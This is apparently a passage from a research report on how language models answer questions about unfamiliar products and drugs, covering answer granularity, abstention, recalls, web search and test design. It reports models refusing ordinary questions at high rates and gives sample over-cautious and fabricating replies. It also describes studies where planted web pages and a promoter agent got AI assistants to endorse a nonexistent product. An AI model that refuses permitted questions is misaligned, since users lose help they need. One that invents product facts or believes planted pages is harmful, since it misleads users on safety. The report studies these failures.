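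Goren and colleagues also used a newer model to check whether the coarser replies were still useful. It compared 100 pairs of replies and rated the coarser one better in 58, the original better in 21 and neither better in the rest. For replies from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, the coarser one was rated better in only 3 of 20 pairs and the original in 12. Often both versions were about equally correct, and the coarser one had only lost detail. But when a product is unfamiliar, even the strongest model's reply may contain few correct details to lose.

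### Specific answers about unfamiliar names

These methods repair an answer after the model has written it. Choosing the right level of detail during writing would take less computation. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) examined whether models have the information to do this. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the conversation requires while asserting only what they have grounds for. Someone who has barely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper might therefore call him "an Australian" or "a cyclist". The researchers call this move to a more general description a Gricean retreat.

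The researchers used 4,492 facts of eight types, such as where a person was born or which company owns a product. For each fact, they had a model invent names to replace the real one and write ten vaguer versions of the answer. They then tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

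The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to distinguish real names from invented ones. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, it scored the real name higher in over 90 percent of random pairs of one real and one invented name. It worked best on layers just before the middle of the model. They trained a second classifier to predict whether the model was about to give a specific or a generic answer. It did no better than chance on the early layers but was much more accurate on the later ones.

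The models seldom acted on this information and mostly gave specific answers, whether the name was real or invented. The researchers also compared the probabilities the models assigned to an incorrect specific answer and a correct generic one. The smallest models favored the generic answer, but larger models favored the specific answer, and more so when the prompt contained more text about the person or thing. A long product description might similarly lead a model to invent details, even if the description contains none of the missing facts.

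This preference may be partly stylistic. The generic answers included "his hometown" and "his birthplace", and few people would write "Allan Peiper was born in his birthplace". The Pythia models were only pre-trained, so we can't tell from these results what later training might achieve. All the unfamiliar names were invented, so real but new products remain untested.

### Training a model to match detail to confidence

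Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tried to train this behavior into four open models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters. They used birth and death dates and places for 1,640 well-known people. They had each model answer every question 20 times, then looked for the most detailed answer that at least 16 of the 20 replies supported. If the replies gave different days for Einstein's birth but agreed on 1879, they trained the model to answer "1879". If enough replies were usable but they didn't agree at any level of detail, they trained it to say that it didn't know.

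Other training questions, such as who wrote a book, came from the collection by Yona and colleagues. For these, the researchers checked whether the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong ones, starting with the least specific level and moving to more specific ones. The model learned to give the most specific answer that passed this check.

To score the results, they gave an abstention 0, a wrong answer −1, and a correct answer a value between 0 and 1 for the uncertainty it removed:

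value = log(initial range / remaining range) / log(initial range / finest range)

For dates, the initial range is 1,000 years and the finest is one day, so an exact date earns 1, a year about 0.54 and a century about 0.18. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being right about the day and a 90 percent chance of being right about the year. The expected score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0 for the exact date and 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.39 for the year, so the model should give the year. If its chance of being right about the year were below 65 percent, and no coarser answer were more likely to be right, it should abstain.

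By this scoring, an exact answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Models may use a lower threshold by default. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open Google model, answered unless its confidence fell below about 39 percent.

The table shows the average scores of Ellinger and Groh's models, multiplied by 100. For the "one fixed level" column, they chose a single level of detail, such as the year, and shortened any more detailed answer to that level. They chose the level that scored best on the test itself.

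| Model and type of question | Original | One fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| LFM 1.2B, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3B, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3B, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 9B, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 9B, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
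| Gemma 31B, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

The three smaller models improved on both dates and places, and they did at least slightly better than with any single fixed level of detail. So they had learned something more useful than always giving the year. DRAG still did better on places for two of them, but it requires generating many answers to each question, while a trained model generates only one.

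Gemma gained on dates and lost slightly on places. On question types left out of the training, its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent. But under a rule that ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, the original model beat the trained one more often than it lost. In 916 of its 1,103 wins, the original had abstained and the trained model had answered wrongly. The training was meant to curb overly specific answers, but it made Gemma guess more. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the threshold of 16 out of 20, which they used for all four models, may be partly responsible.

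Under the same rule, a program that always gave an uninformative answer such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not. A developer who optimized for this rule alone could end up with a model whose answers contain almost no information.

Agreement among answers is a risky training signal for unfamiliar products. A model asked 20 times about a new generator might answer "nine hours" 16 times because nine hours is a common figure for generators. Training on agreement would then teach the model to state that figure as a fact about this generator. A better training target, which nobody has yet tested, would attribute the figure to the category: "Generators of this size often run for about nine hours, but I have no figure for this one."

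### Models that decline the whole question

Some models have the opposite problem. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about items picked at random from Wikidata, a public database. For each question, the model had to write a short overview of one item, such as a person, company or painting, and include three particular facts. Every model answered ten sets of 150 questions.

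GPT-oss-20b declined to answer 56 percent of the questions, GPT-5 mini 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 49 percent. These models are now more than a year old, and frequent refusal wasn't typical even then. GPT-5 declined 10 percent and had the highest score, while GPT-4.1 mini declined less than 1 percent.

GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored almost the same, 49.6 and 48.1 percent, but in very different ways. When GPT-5 mini answered, its reply failed to match the subject 8 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. But roughly a third of GPT-5 mini's score came from questions it didn't answer, because an abstention earned one of the three available points.

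Larger commercial models were much better at describing the right subject than at getting the details right. Their replies missed the subject 12 percent of the time on average, compared with 55 percent for the smallest models. Even when the larger models described the right subject, they got 24 to 38 percent of the requested facts wrong. They could have given the overview and left out the uncertain details.

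Robertson and colleagues suggest "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer also tells the user how to find reliable information. They did not test it, but two other papers describe similar designs. *Never the Number* (2026) calls refusal handling the weakest part of most systems, and requires that when a system refuses a request, it tells the user what it can do. For example, it could list the closest questions it can answer or pass the user to a person. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) gives a specific reason for declining, including whether its database lacks the subject entirely or only the fact the user needs. A model could similarly say either "I have no information on this brand" or "I have information on this brand but not on this model".

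If the product could hurt someone, however, pointing to the manual doesn't replace a warning.

### Three replies about a generator

Suppose the user in the rain has a generator called the "Norvane 4500", a name made up for this example. The user asks both whether it can run in the garage with the door open and how long it will run on a tank of fuel.

A fabricating reply:

> Yes, with the door fully open. The Norvane 4500 has a carbon monoxide sensor that shuts the engine off. It runs for about nine hours on a full tank.

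An over-cautious reply:

> I don't have any information about the Norvane 4500. Please consult the manual or contact the manufacturer before using it.

A good reply:

> If it runs on gasoline, diesel or propane, it isn't safe to run in the garage, even with the door open. The exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which can kill you before you notice it. The generator needs to be outdoors, at least 20 feet from the house, and you should check the manual before starting it in the rain. I have no information on the Norvane 4500, so I don't know if it has a carbon monoxide shut-off, but it needs to stay outside even if it does. I don't know its exact running time either, but portable generators usually run for several hours on a tank, and less under a heavy load.

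The good reply is longer, but the user can act on its first sentence and read the rest later. It starts with the warning because the risk is far above the threshold for giving one.

### Three replies about a drug

Another user takes gemfibrozil and has a new prescription for "zelovastatin", also a made-up name. The user asks whether the two are safe together and how much zelovastatin to take.

A fabricating reply:

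> Yes, they're safe together. Unlike older statins, zelovastatin doesn't interact with gemfibrozil. The usual dose is 20 mg in the evening.

An over-cautious reply:

> I can't give medical advice about specific medications. Please speak to a healthcare professional. This response may contain errors.

A good reply:

> Before you take the first dose, it's important to call your pharmacist or doctor and make sure they know you take gemfibrozil. The ending "-vastatin" suggests this is a statin. Statins can damage muscle, and gemfibrozil can make that more likely. I have no information on zelovastatin, so I don't know how strongly the two interact or what dose is right for you. Once they confirm you can take both, the dose on your prescription label is the one to follow. If you've already taken them together and have severe muscle pain, weakness or dark urine, you need medical help right away.

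The over-cautious reply also tells the user to ask a professional, but gives no reason to call before the first dose. The user might wait until the next appointment and never mention gemfibrozil. The good reply explains that the call is urgent and tells the user what to say.

The two good replies contain the same kinds of statement:

| Part of the reply | Generator | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| What to do first | Keep it out of the garage if it burns fuel | Call the pharmacist or doctor before the first dose |
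| Inferred from the category | The exhaust contains carbon monoxide; a tank probably lasts several hours | It is probably a statin; it can damage muscle, and gemfibrozil may raise the risk |
| Unknown for this product | Shut-off sensor, exact running time, use in the rain | Strength of the interaction, correct dose |

The generator reply gives a typical running time, but the drug reply gives no typical dose. A user who relies on "several hours" may run out of fuel early, which is a nuisance, but relying on a typical dose can be dangerous. Most statins come in tablets of 5 to 80 milligrams, but the highest approved daily dose of cerivastatin was 0.8 milligrams, so even a 5-milligram dose would have been more than six times the maximum. A coarser answer is therefore suitable only if the user would be safe acting on any value it allows.

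### Stating the basis and naming the missing fact

Both good replies give the reason for the inference: the generator burns fuel, and the drug's name ends in "-vastatin". The user can check these reasons more easily than the conclusions. Someone next to the generator can see whether it has a fuel tank, and a pharmacist can immediately correct a wrong guess about the drug's class. A developer can't count on models to give the reason without being asked, since small models that relied on a class affix rarely mentioned it in their explanations.

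Stating the basis for a less specific answer also keeps people from mistaking it for a fact about the product. "It runs for several hours" sounds as if the model has looked up this generator and rounded the figure, while "Portable generators usually run for several hours" shows that the estimate comes from the category. Goren and colleagues similarly recommend that systems used for high-stakes questions disclose when they have made an answer less specific.

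One standard sentence, such as "This information may be inaccurate, so please verify it," can't adequately cover all of this. It applies equally to the carbon monoxide warning, which is nearly certain, and to the running time, which is a rough guess. Users have reason to doubt the warning if they take the sentence seriously, and may rely on the guess if they ignore it.

Hedging an individual claim is better, but it can still leave unclear which part is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh note that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. "Probably safe with gemfibrozil" is worse, because the user can't tell whether the model has weak evidence about this drug or none at all.

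Naming the missing fact shows the user what to check. Suppose a reply makes six statements about the generator and only the one about the shut-off sensor is a guess. After a general disclaimer, a careful user would have to check all six. If the reply specifies that the model has no information on the sensor, the user only has to check the label or manual for that feature.

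## When to look the product up or ask the user

A model can't infer some facts that matter for safety from a product's category, however well it understands that category. Two recalls from 2026 are examples.

In April, Generac recalled about 149,400 portable generators because fuel can leak from the carburetor, the part that mixes fuel with air. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Portable generators sold at Home Depot, Lowe's recalled for possible fuel leak* (2026), the company had received 114 reports of leaks but none of injuries. At about one report for every 1,300 machines, someone who had used hundreds of them might never have seen a leak. A model can infer that any gasoline generator might leak, but not that this fault affects machines sold between May 2025 and February 2026, or that owners have to check both the model and serial numbers.

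On 20 August, Goal Zero recalled about 46,200 battery power stations because the circuit board can overheat. CPSC's *Goal Zero Recalls YETI 3000X Power Stations* (2026) tells owners to stop using them immediately and install a free firmware update. Knowing the product's category might be enough for a model to guess that a large battery could catch fire, but hardly enough to guess that the remedy would be a software update. After the recall, two identical-looking power stations can also differ in safety depending on whether the update has been installed, which only the owner can find out.

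### Facts that the category can't supply

Recalls are one of four kinds of fact that a model should look up or leave open:

| Fact | Why the category doesn't settle it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The fault may affect only some models, serial numbers or production dates | The regulator's or manufacturer's recall page |
| Dose | It varies between drugs of one class, and between forms of one drug | The prescription label, the official drug label or a pharmacist |
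| Interaction found after approval | The evidence comes from patients who took both drugs | The current official label or a pharmacist |
| Legal status | A government can change it while the product stays the same | The current text of the law or the regulator's website |

Models can get doses wrong even for drugs that are covered extensively in their training data. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 to list every form and strength available in the US for each of 290 medications. It got the full list right for 138. Across the rest, it left out 358 forms that exist and invented 330 that don't.

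The researchers also had GPT-4o write instructions for taking 38 drugs, and found drug errors in six. For diltiazem, an old heart and blood pressure drug, it wrote 60 mg twice a day. That schedule suits the 12-hour form, but GPT-4o had chosen the immediate-release form, which patients should take four times a day. So even knowing the exact ingredient may not be enough to determine the dose.

### Familiar products whose status has changed

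Like the recalled carbon monoxide detectors, Goal Zero's power station was not new. It had been on sale since May 2020, so a model with a June 2026 cutoff may well recognize the name and still miss the August recall. Noticing unfamiliar names would not prevent this error, so the model also has to consider whether the fact it needs is the kind that changes.

Shops in the US sold ephedra, a plant extract, as a weight-loss supplement for years, until the FDA banned such supplements in 2004. A language model trained on text up to 2003 would have learned a lot about ephedra, most of it consistent with the supplement being legal. A confident answer that it was legal would have been justified in 2003 but wrong a year later.

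A product's status can also change more than once. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice to the model that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. A model whose training data ended in late June could have learned about the release and the suspension, and would then wrongly report that Fable 5 was still unavailable.

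The risk grows as a model ages. If a share r of products in a category is recalled each month, the chance that a given product has been recalled since the cutoff, m months ago, is

P(recalled since cutoff) = 1 − (1 − r)^m

Suppose one product in a thousand is recalled each month, which is probably too high for most categories. Claude Fable 5.1 has a June 2026 cutoff and will be available until at least September 2027, 15 months later. By then, the chance that a given product has been recalled since the cutoff is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5 percent. That is three times the 0.5 percent chance of danger above which a reassurance was unjustified in the example of the heater and the dog. By that standard, a model shouldn't assure owners that there has been no recall, even though it would be right more than 98 percent of the time.

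If every reply about a household product mentioned possible recalls, people would soon stop reading the warnings. The model can instead search for a recall and bring up the subject only if it finds one or the user asked.

Statutes offer a cleaner way to study changes of status because each version has a date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a method for writing questions about amendments made after a model's cutoff. A program picks a provision that has changed since the cutoff and compares the old and new versions. It discards editorial changes and keeps substantive ones, such as a different deadline, threshold or amount. It then writes a case that takes place after the cutoff, so that the correct answer depends on the new version.

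The same method would work for products. A tester could pick a supplement that has since been banned or a power station that has since been recalled, and ask the model whether someone can use it today. The date in the question is essential because "Was this supplement legal in 2003?" and "Is it legal now?" can have different correct answers, and a model that has only the old answer may give it to both.

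### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish instructions that apply to these cases. Anthropic's most detailed ones are its *system prompts*, the text a model receives before the user's first message. In the 9 November 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 that its reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. The model should not confirm or deny claims about later events if it can't verify them without a search. Where its knowledge could be out of date, it should say so and point the user to web search.

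This rule guards against denying that a new product exists, and it would also keep the model from dismissing a recall it hasn't learned about. But it covers only what to believe. Suppose a user without web search writes, "I heard the YETI 3000X was recalled. Can I leave mine charging tonight?" Replying that it can't confirm the recall would satisfy the rule, but the model should also tell the user to leave the machine switched off until they have checked, since one night without it is a much smaller harm than a fire.

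For children's over-the-counter medicines, the November instructions go much further. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. With web search, it should find the product's label and check it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, the US government's site for drug labels. Without search, or if it can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory but refer the user to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

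This is close to what all four kinds of fact in the table need, but the rule applies only if the user mentions that the medicine is for a child. If an adult asks for the dose of a drug approved last month, only the general rule about uncertain memories applies, and that rule depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

In April, Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7 to try a search or another tool before asking the user for missing information. It was to ask first only if it couldn't answer the request without the missing detail, and to search again if the results were off target. The November version, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), no longer has that passage. It tells the model to look for a suitable tool before concluding that it lacks one, and to try answering an ambiguous question before asking for clarification.

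The change may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only one version of the system prompt for each current model, and that this version is used in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use unpublished versions, which may still contain the old passage. The published prompts also don't apply to software that other companies build on Claude.

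Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, is more general. The January 2026 version says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business deploying it. So a hardware store's chatbot restricted to the store's catalog should still warn a customer about running a generator in the garage.

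OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version. Two of them, "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", are guidelines, the weakest level, which conversational context can override. "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" is not among the user-level rules and guidelines. That ordering suits the generator case, because a user who asks for a one-word answer may be waiving the caveats about running time but hasn't waived the warning about carbon monoxide.

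The first Model Spec, from May 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a reply that gives only a hedged warning about the generator is still better than no answer.

The companies differ mainly in how specific they are. Anthropic gives its models a date, a rule for claims after that date and a procedure for one kind of dose, while OpenAI's two guidelines leave more to the model's judgment. OpenAI's approach covers more cases, but Anthropic's is easier to check, since anyone can test whether a model gave a child's dose from memory. Neither approach shows what the models actually do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a "north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

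### How much searching helps

All of this depends on search improving the answer. In the best direct test on medicines, search improved answers on average but made one kind much worse.

Henry and colleagues gave GPT-4o 83 lists of three to six medications, each with full instructions for taking them. Each list contained one interacting pair or none, according to Lexicomp, a professional drug reference. GPT-4o had to reply with only the names of the two drugs or "No interaction". It answered each list five times from memory and five times with a single web search.

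With the search, the average share of correct answers rose from 54.7 to 69.2 percent. The gain came from interactions that call for monitoring or a change in treatment. But for the lists with no interaction, GPT-4o's median fell from five correct answers out of five from memory to two out of five after searching.

The number of pairs may explain part of this. A list of n drugs contains

n(n − 1) / 2

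pairs, which is 3 pairs for three drugs and 15 for six. Web pages about medicines mention interactions far more often than they state that two drugs are safe together. Suppose searching gives each harmless pair a 6 percent chance of looking dangerous. With three drugs, the model would clear the list 83 percent of the time (0.94³), but with six drugs only 40 percent of the time (0.94¹⁵). A model that looked up every pair separately in a drug reference might avoid much of this, though the experiment allowed only one search.

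Other features of the test make the result hard to generalize. The runs with search used a separate version of GPT-4o, so search may not account for the whole difference. The required format had no place to note that an interaction was minor or that the evidence was weak. Some pages may have described real interactions that Lexicomp doesn't list. GPT-4o is also now far behind the best models, which can run many searches and compare the results.

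As with the statin warning, a false alarm does little harm if the advice is to ask a pharmacist, but mistakenly telling someone to stop taking a drug could do real harm.

False alarms also occur without any search. *DART* (2025) tested models on whether drugs interact. GPT-4o working alone found 79 percent of the interactions, but 31 percent of its alarms were false. *DART* also reports that even small open models could identify complex interactions effectively when given summaries of official Italian drug documents. Unlike in an open web search, somebody had already chosen a reliable source for these models.

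Newer models don't all benefit equally from retrieval. In *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), two qualified reviewers rated prescriptions that four models wrote for 12 patient profiles, with and without retrieved documents. Only GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher with the documents on all five measures, and its largest gain was from 4.25 to 4.54. With so few patient profiles, differences that small could easily be chance.

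### When the search results are false

A search can also return pages written to mislead. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that came to light in March 2026. Paid services had published many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that doesn't exist, and several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice.

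Their own experiment instead measured whether models come to accept a false claim. In each trial, six AI agents exchanged messages and searched a small simulated web for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to promote the claim and publish articles supporting it. The other five could accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain, and those that accepted it also published supporting articles. All 540 claims asserted that a named thing belongs to a category, so the experiment tests the step that category inference depends on.

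The ten models accepted 0 to 9 percent of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds, 34 to 96 percent of the honest agents had accepted them, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. The average across these communication arrangements was 40 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 50 percent for GPT-5.5. Larger models were not consistently less likely to accept the claims.

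Claims about commerce were among the easiest to spread. Agents using Qwen, a family of open models, accepted 98 percent of them, compared with 72 percent of those about mathematics. Yu and colleagues suggest that new products appear so routinely that an invented one doesn't stand out.

The simulated web began with ordinary background pages that didn't mention the invented things, so every page an agent found about them came from the promoter or from an agent the promoter had convinced. Someone who searches for a small importer's new generator may be in a similar position if the only pages about it are the seller's listing and copies of that listing. Ten such pages count as one source, just as 20 heaters with switches from four factories count as about four examples.

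We can't tell from this experiment how often a single search misleads a single chatbot, because the agents also heard from one another and kept memories between rounds. Every claim was false, so we also can't tell whether the more resistant models would reject real new products.

For one small Qwen model, 84 percent of honest agents accepted the claims when nobody intervened. A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered this only to 80 percent. Labeling the background pages as official made almost no difference, presumably because those pages didn't mention the invented thing. Articles that refuted the particular claim lowered acceptance to 57 percent, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 28 percent. Acceptance hardly changed when the promoter stopped posting.

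The model needs an official page about the specific unfamiliar product. A regulator's general advice on power stations isn't evidence that a particular brand exists or is safe. Adding a disclaimer also doesn't make a recommendation based on unreliable pages acceptable. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a study of manipulated web content, counts "Consider X for managing Y (discuss with your doctor first)" as an endorsement of X, because the user still gets the recommendation.

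The model can check a product page against what it knows about the category. If a shop lists a gasoline generator as safe for indoor use, the model has much better reason to trust what it has learned about gasoline engines. It can add a warning based on a sales page, but it should need far stronger evidence to drop one that follows from how the product works. Models may not make this check unprompted. The Qwen agents' acceptance rate was 82 percent even for claims that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible.

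### What to do first

The user in the rain can now get help in a definite order:

1. Give any urgent warning that the category supports, with its condition: if the machine burns fuel, keep it out of the garage.
2. If a search tool is available, look up the exact product, starting with the regulator and the manufacturer.
3. Ask the user only for a feature that would change the advice and that the search didn't settle.
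4. For anything still missing, name the fact and point to the label, the manual or a pharmacist.

The warning comes before the search because searching takes time and may fail. Current products seem to allow this, since Anthropic tells the model in its September 2026 instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 not to repeat in its final reply what it wrote before using a tool. Following that instruction could cause a user who reads only the last paragraph to miss a warning written above a long series of searches, so a serious warning is worth repeating in a few words.

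Under the same instructions, Claude should give life-saving information about illegal drugs, such as dangerous interactions and signs of an overdose, but no dosing protocol. An unfamiliar prescription drug calls for a similar separation of warnings from doses, but here the reason is that the model doesn't know the dose.

In the second step, a search that finds no recall is useful but not conclusive. Suppose 1 percent of such products are under recall and a search finds the notice 90 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance of a recall is

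(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) = 0.1 percent

If the user gives a different brand name from the one on the recall notice, the search might find only half of the recalls, and the chance of a missed recall would be 0.5 percent. The accurate reply is "I found no recall for this model as of today", along with the names the assistant searched for.

The value of asking the user a question is how much the answer would reduce the expected harm. In the garage example, it is worth asking whether the machine has a fuel tank or a battery, but not worth asking about a shut-off sensor.

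Even when a question is valuable, the assistant should give a conditional warning in the same reply instead of waiting for the answer. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the machine burns fuel and a 40 percent chance that it runs on a battery. Running a fuel-burning machine in the garage would do 1,000 units of harm, and leaving a battery unit in the rain would do 10. Telling the user to keep the machine outside has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Asking about the fuel tank and waiting for an answer would make the advice right, but if there is a 5 percent chance that the user starts the machine in the garage in the meantime, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30. Giving a conditional warning along with the question avoids nearly all of both harms.

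Some questions become worth asking only after a search. If the search turns up Generac's recall, the model can ask for the generator's model and serial numbers. It also needs to ask whether the owner has put fuel in it and, if so, whether any leaked, because FOX 2 Detroit reports that the free repair is for recalled generators that have leaked after fueling or that the owner hasn't filled.

When the model sends the user to a label, it helps to say exactly where the label is. A photo caption in CPSC's notice places the YETI 3000X name on the underside of the power station, but the description places it on the underside of the lid. The power station weighs about 92 pounds, so the owner should look under the lid before trying to turn the whole unit over.

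## Testing whether a model does this well

One good reply about a generator doesn't show that a model can reason reliably about unfamiliar products. It may just have learned a standard warning about generators. To find out, a tester needs many unfamiliar products and a score that counts both errors, invented facts and withheld warnings. A tester could proceed like this:

1. Collect unfamiliar products from several sources, and check that the model is unlikely to have learned about them.
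2. Write two questions about each product, one that its category settles and one that it doesn't.
3. Add some products whose names suggest the wrong category.
4. Ask each question in a user's ordinary words, in a new conversation, with web search off. Repeat the test with search on if users will have it.
5. Have an AI judge mark the replies, and have people mark a sample of them to check the judge.
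6. Score the two kinds of question separately and together, with confidence intervals.

### Three sources of products

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented products | Whether the model makes up facts, since no specific fact about the product can be true | Whether the model denies that real products exist |
| Real post-cutoff products | How the model handles the new products that users ask about | Whether a correct specific answer was a lucky guess or came from early publicity |
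| Rare older products | How the model handles products that few people have written about | Whether the model lacked a fact or had learned it from a single page |

Invented products are the easiest test items to produce, because a program can generate any number of them. But they shouldn't be the only test items, because a model can't distinguish a new product's name from an invented one.

For real new drugs, a tester can start with the FDA's list of novel approvals, which had 46 entries for 2026 by 9 October. Twenty-three of them came after June, the cutoff of the newest Claude models. With a sample that small, if a model handled about half of the drugs correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 30 to 70 percent.

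"Novel" on this list means new to the US market, so an approval date doesn't prove that a drug is unfamiliar. One of the 23 is bevacizumab-vikg, which treats an eye disease. Doctors have used other bevacizumab products against cancer for two decades, and a model could have learned a great deal about them.

*BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a medical test up to date. A program collects recent drug labels, trial reports and clinical guidelines, GPT-4o drafts questions and answers, and experts review them. The first edition has 2,280 question-and-answer pairs from 162 documents. These date from January 2024 to February 2025, after the December 2023 cutoff of the four models tested. The documents are no longer new to current models, but the same program could collect newer ones.

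A tester would have to change the method before using it for unfamiliar products. The models received the source text with each question, so the scores measure how well they read rather than what they do when they lack a fact. With the text supplied, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.92 out of 1 on drug labels. A new document can also describe an old product, as in the sample question that asks for the starting dose of Iclusig, a leukemia drug that has been on the US market since 2012.

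The models were sometimes too cautious. In the error analysis of the trial reports, 83 of 91 incorrect answers were "Not available", and Bhattarai and colleagues note that models sometimes replied this way when the answer was in the text.

A tester can check answers about rare older products against real manuals, but nobody outside the developer can easily tell what the model has learned about those products. A test that uses rare older, invented and new products should report a separate result for each kind, because an average could hide that a model handles invented products well but denies that new ones exist.

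### Checking that a product was absent from training

If a model's training data is public, the tester can search it for the product's name. The search should cover different spellings and capitalization, as well as the product's model number. For a drug, it should also cover the ingredient and any code name from its development. Finding nothing shows only that the name is absent from that data.

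For other models, the tester has to rely on dates, comparing the cutoff with the product's first public mention, which may be a patent, a trial registration or an approval abroad. If the developer gives two cutoffs, the later one is safer.

The tester can also check directly whether the model knows product-specific facts, for example by asking it 100 four-choice questions about them. Random guessing would get about 25 right, and would get 34 or more right only about 3 percent of the time. However, a model can use the category to do better than random guessing, for instance when one option is the usual tablet strength. The tester should therefore ask the same questions again, replacing each real name with an invented one from the same category. If the model does clearly better with the real names, it has probably learned something about those products.

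When a test uses invented product names, the tester should search the web to check that no real product has the same name. A company may announce one after the first search, so the tester should search again on the day of the test. Keeping some names unpublished also helps, because later models may train on a published list.

### How PhantomBench works

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), from the University of British Columbia, is the largest test with invented names. Its names were made by a program that recombined parts of real terms and names from 17 datasets covering medicine, science, law, events and creative works. For a technical term, the program replaced half the words, sometimes with a blend of two others. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For an event, it joined a common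 pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner".

This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared there. They also removed some names built on overused patterns, which left 62,411.

Dolma ends in 2023, so a name that came into use later could have gone undetected. The researchers checked 2,260 items with a web search, which flagged 104 (4.6 percent) as existing. Excluding these made little difference to the results.

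The researchers asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each reply abstained. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that didn't. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all 62,411 items:

| Type of question | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
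| Does it exist? | 16.2% |
| When? | about 22% |
| Where? | about 29% |
| What does it mean? | 33.4% |

Across all the questions, the rate ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Another 17 models or model versions answered questions about smaller selections. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent commercial model, had a rate of 6 percent when asked whether invented terms exist and 42 percent when asked what they mean. So a model can often recognize that a term is doubtful and still explain it to a user who assumes it exists. Test questions about products should therefore also assume the product exists, as owners do.

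Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably lowered the rate. On the meaning of invented terms, Llama 3 had a rate of 51 percent with 70 billion parameters and 26 percent with 8 billion. On medical terms, the specialized model MedGemma had a lower rate than its general counterpart (47 versus 90 percent), but BioMistral had a higher rate than its counterpart (76 versus 67 percent).

A low rate can also come from general caution. Jung and Gonen asked the same kinds of questions about common real things, and the three models that abstained most on invented items also tended to abstain more on these. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, since a common concept may have no date or place of origin, but a tester who used only invented items could not have noticed the unreasonable ones.

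The researchers also compared invented items with rare real ones, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and item type, abstention rates for invented and rare items correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common items. Invented items are therefore a useful stand-in for rare ones when comparing models, although the correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. The study has no separate group of real items from after the training cutoff, so it can't show whether the same holds for them.

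Replies that abstain can still contain fabrications. The researchers read 64 of them and found false claims about related things in 11. A judge that stops reading at "I'm not familiar with this" would miss these claims.

### When information is not a hallucination

Jung and Gonen rely on the rule that "providing any information about a non-existent concept is hallucination by definition". This makes scoring easy because nobody needs to look up the right answer.

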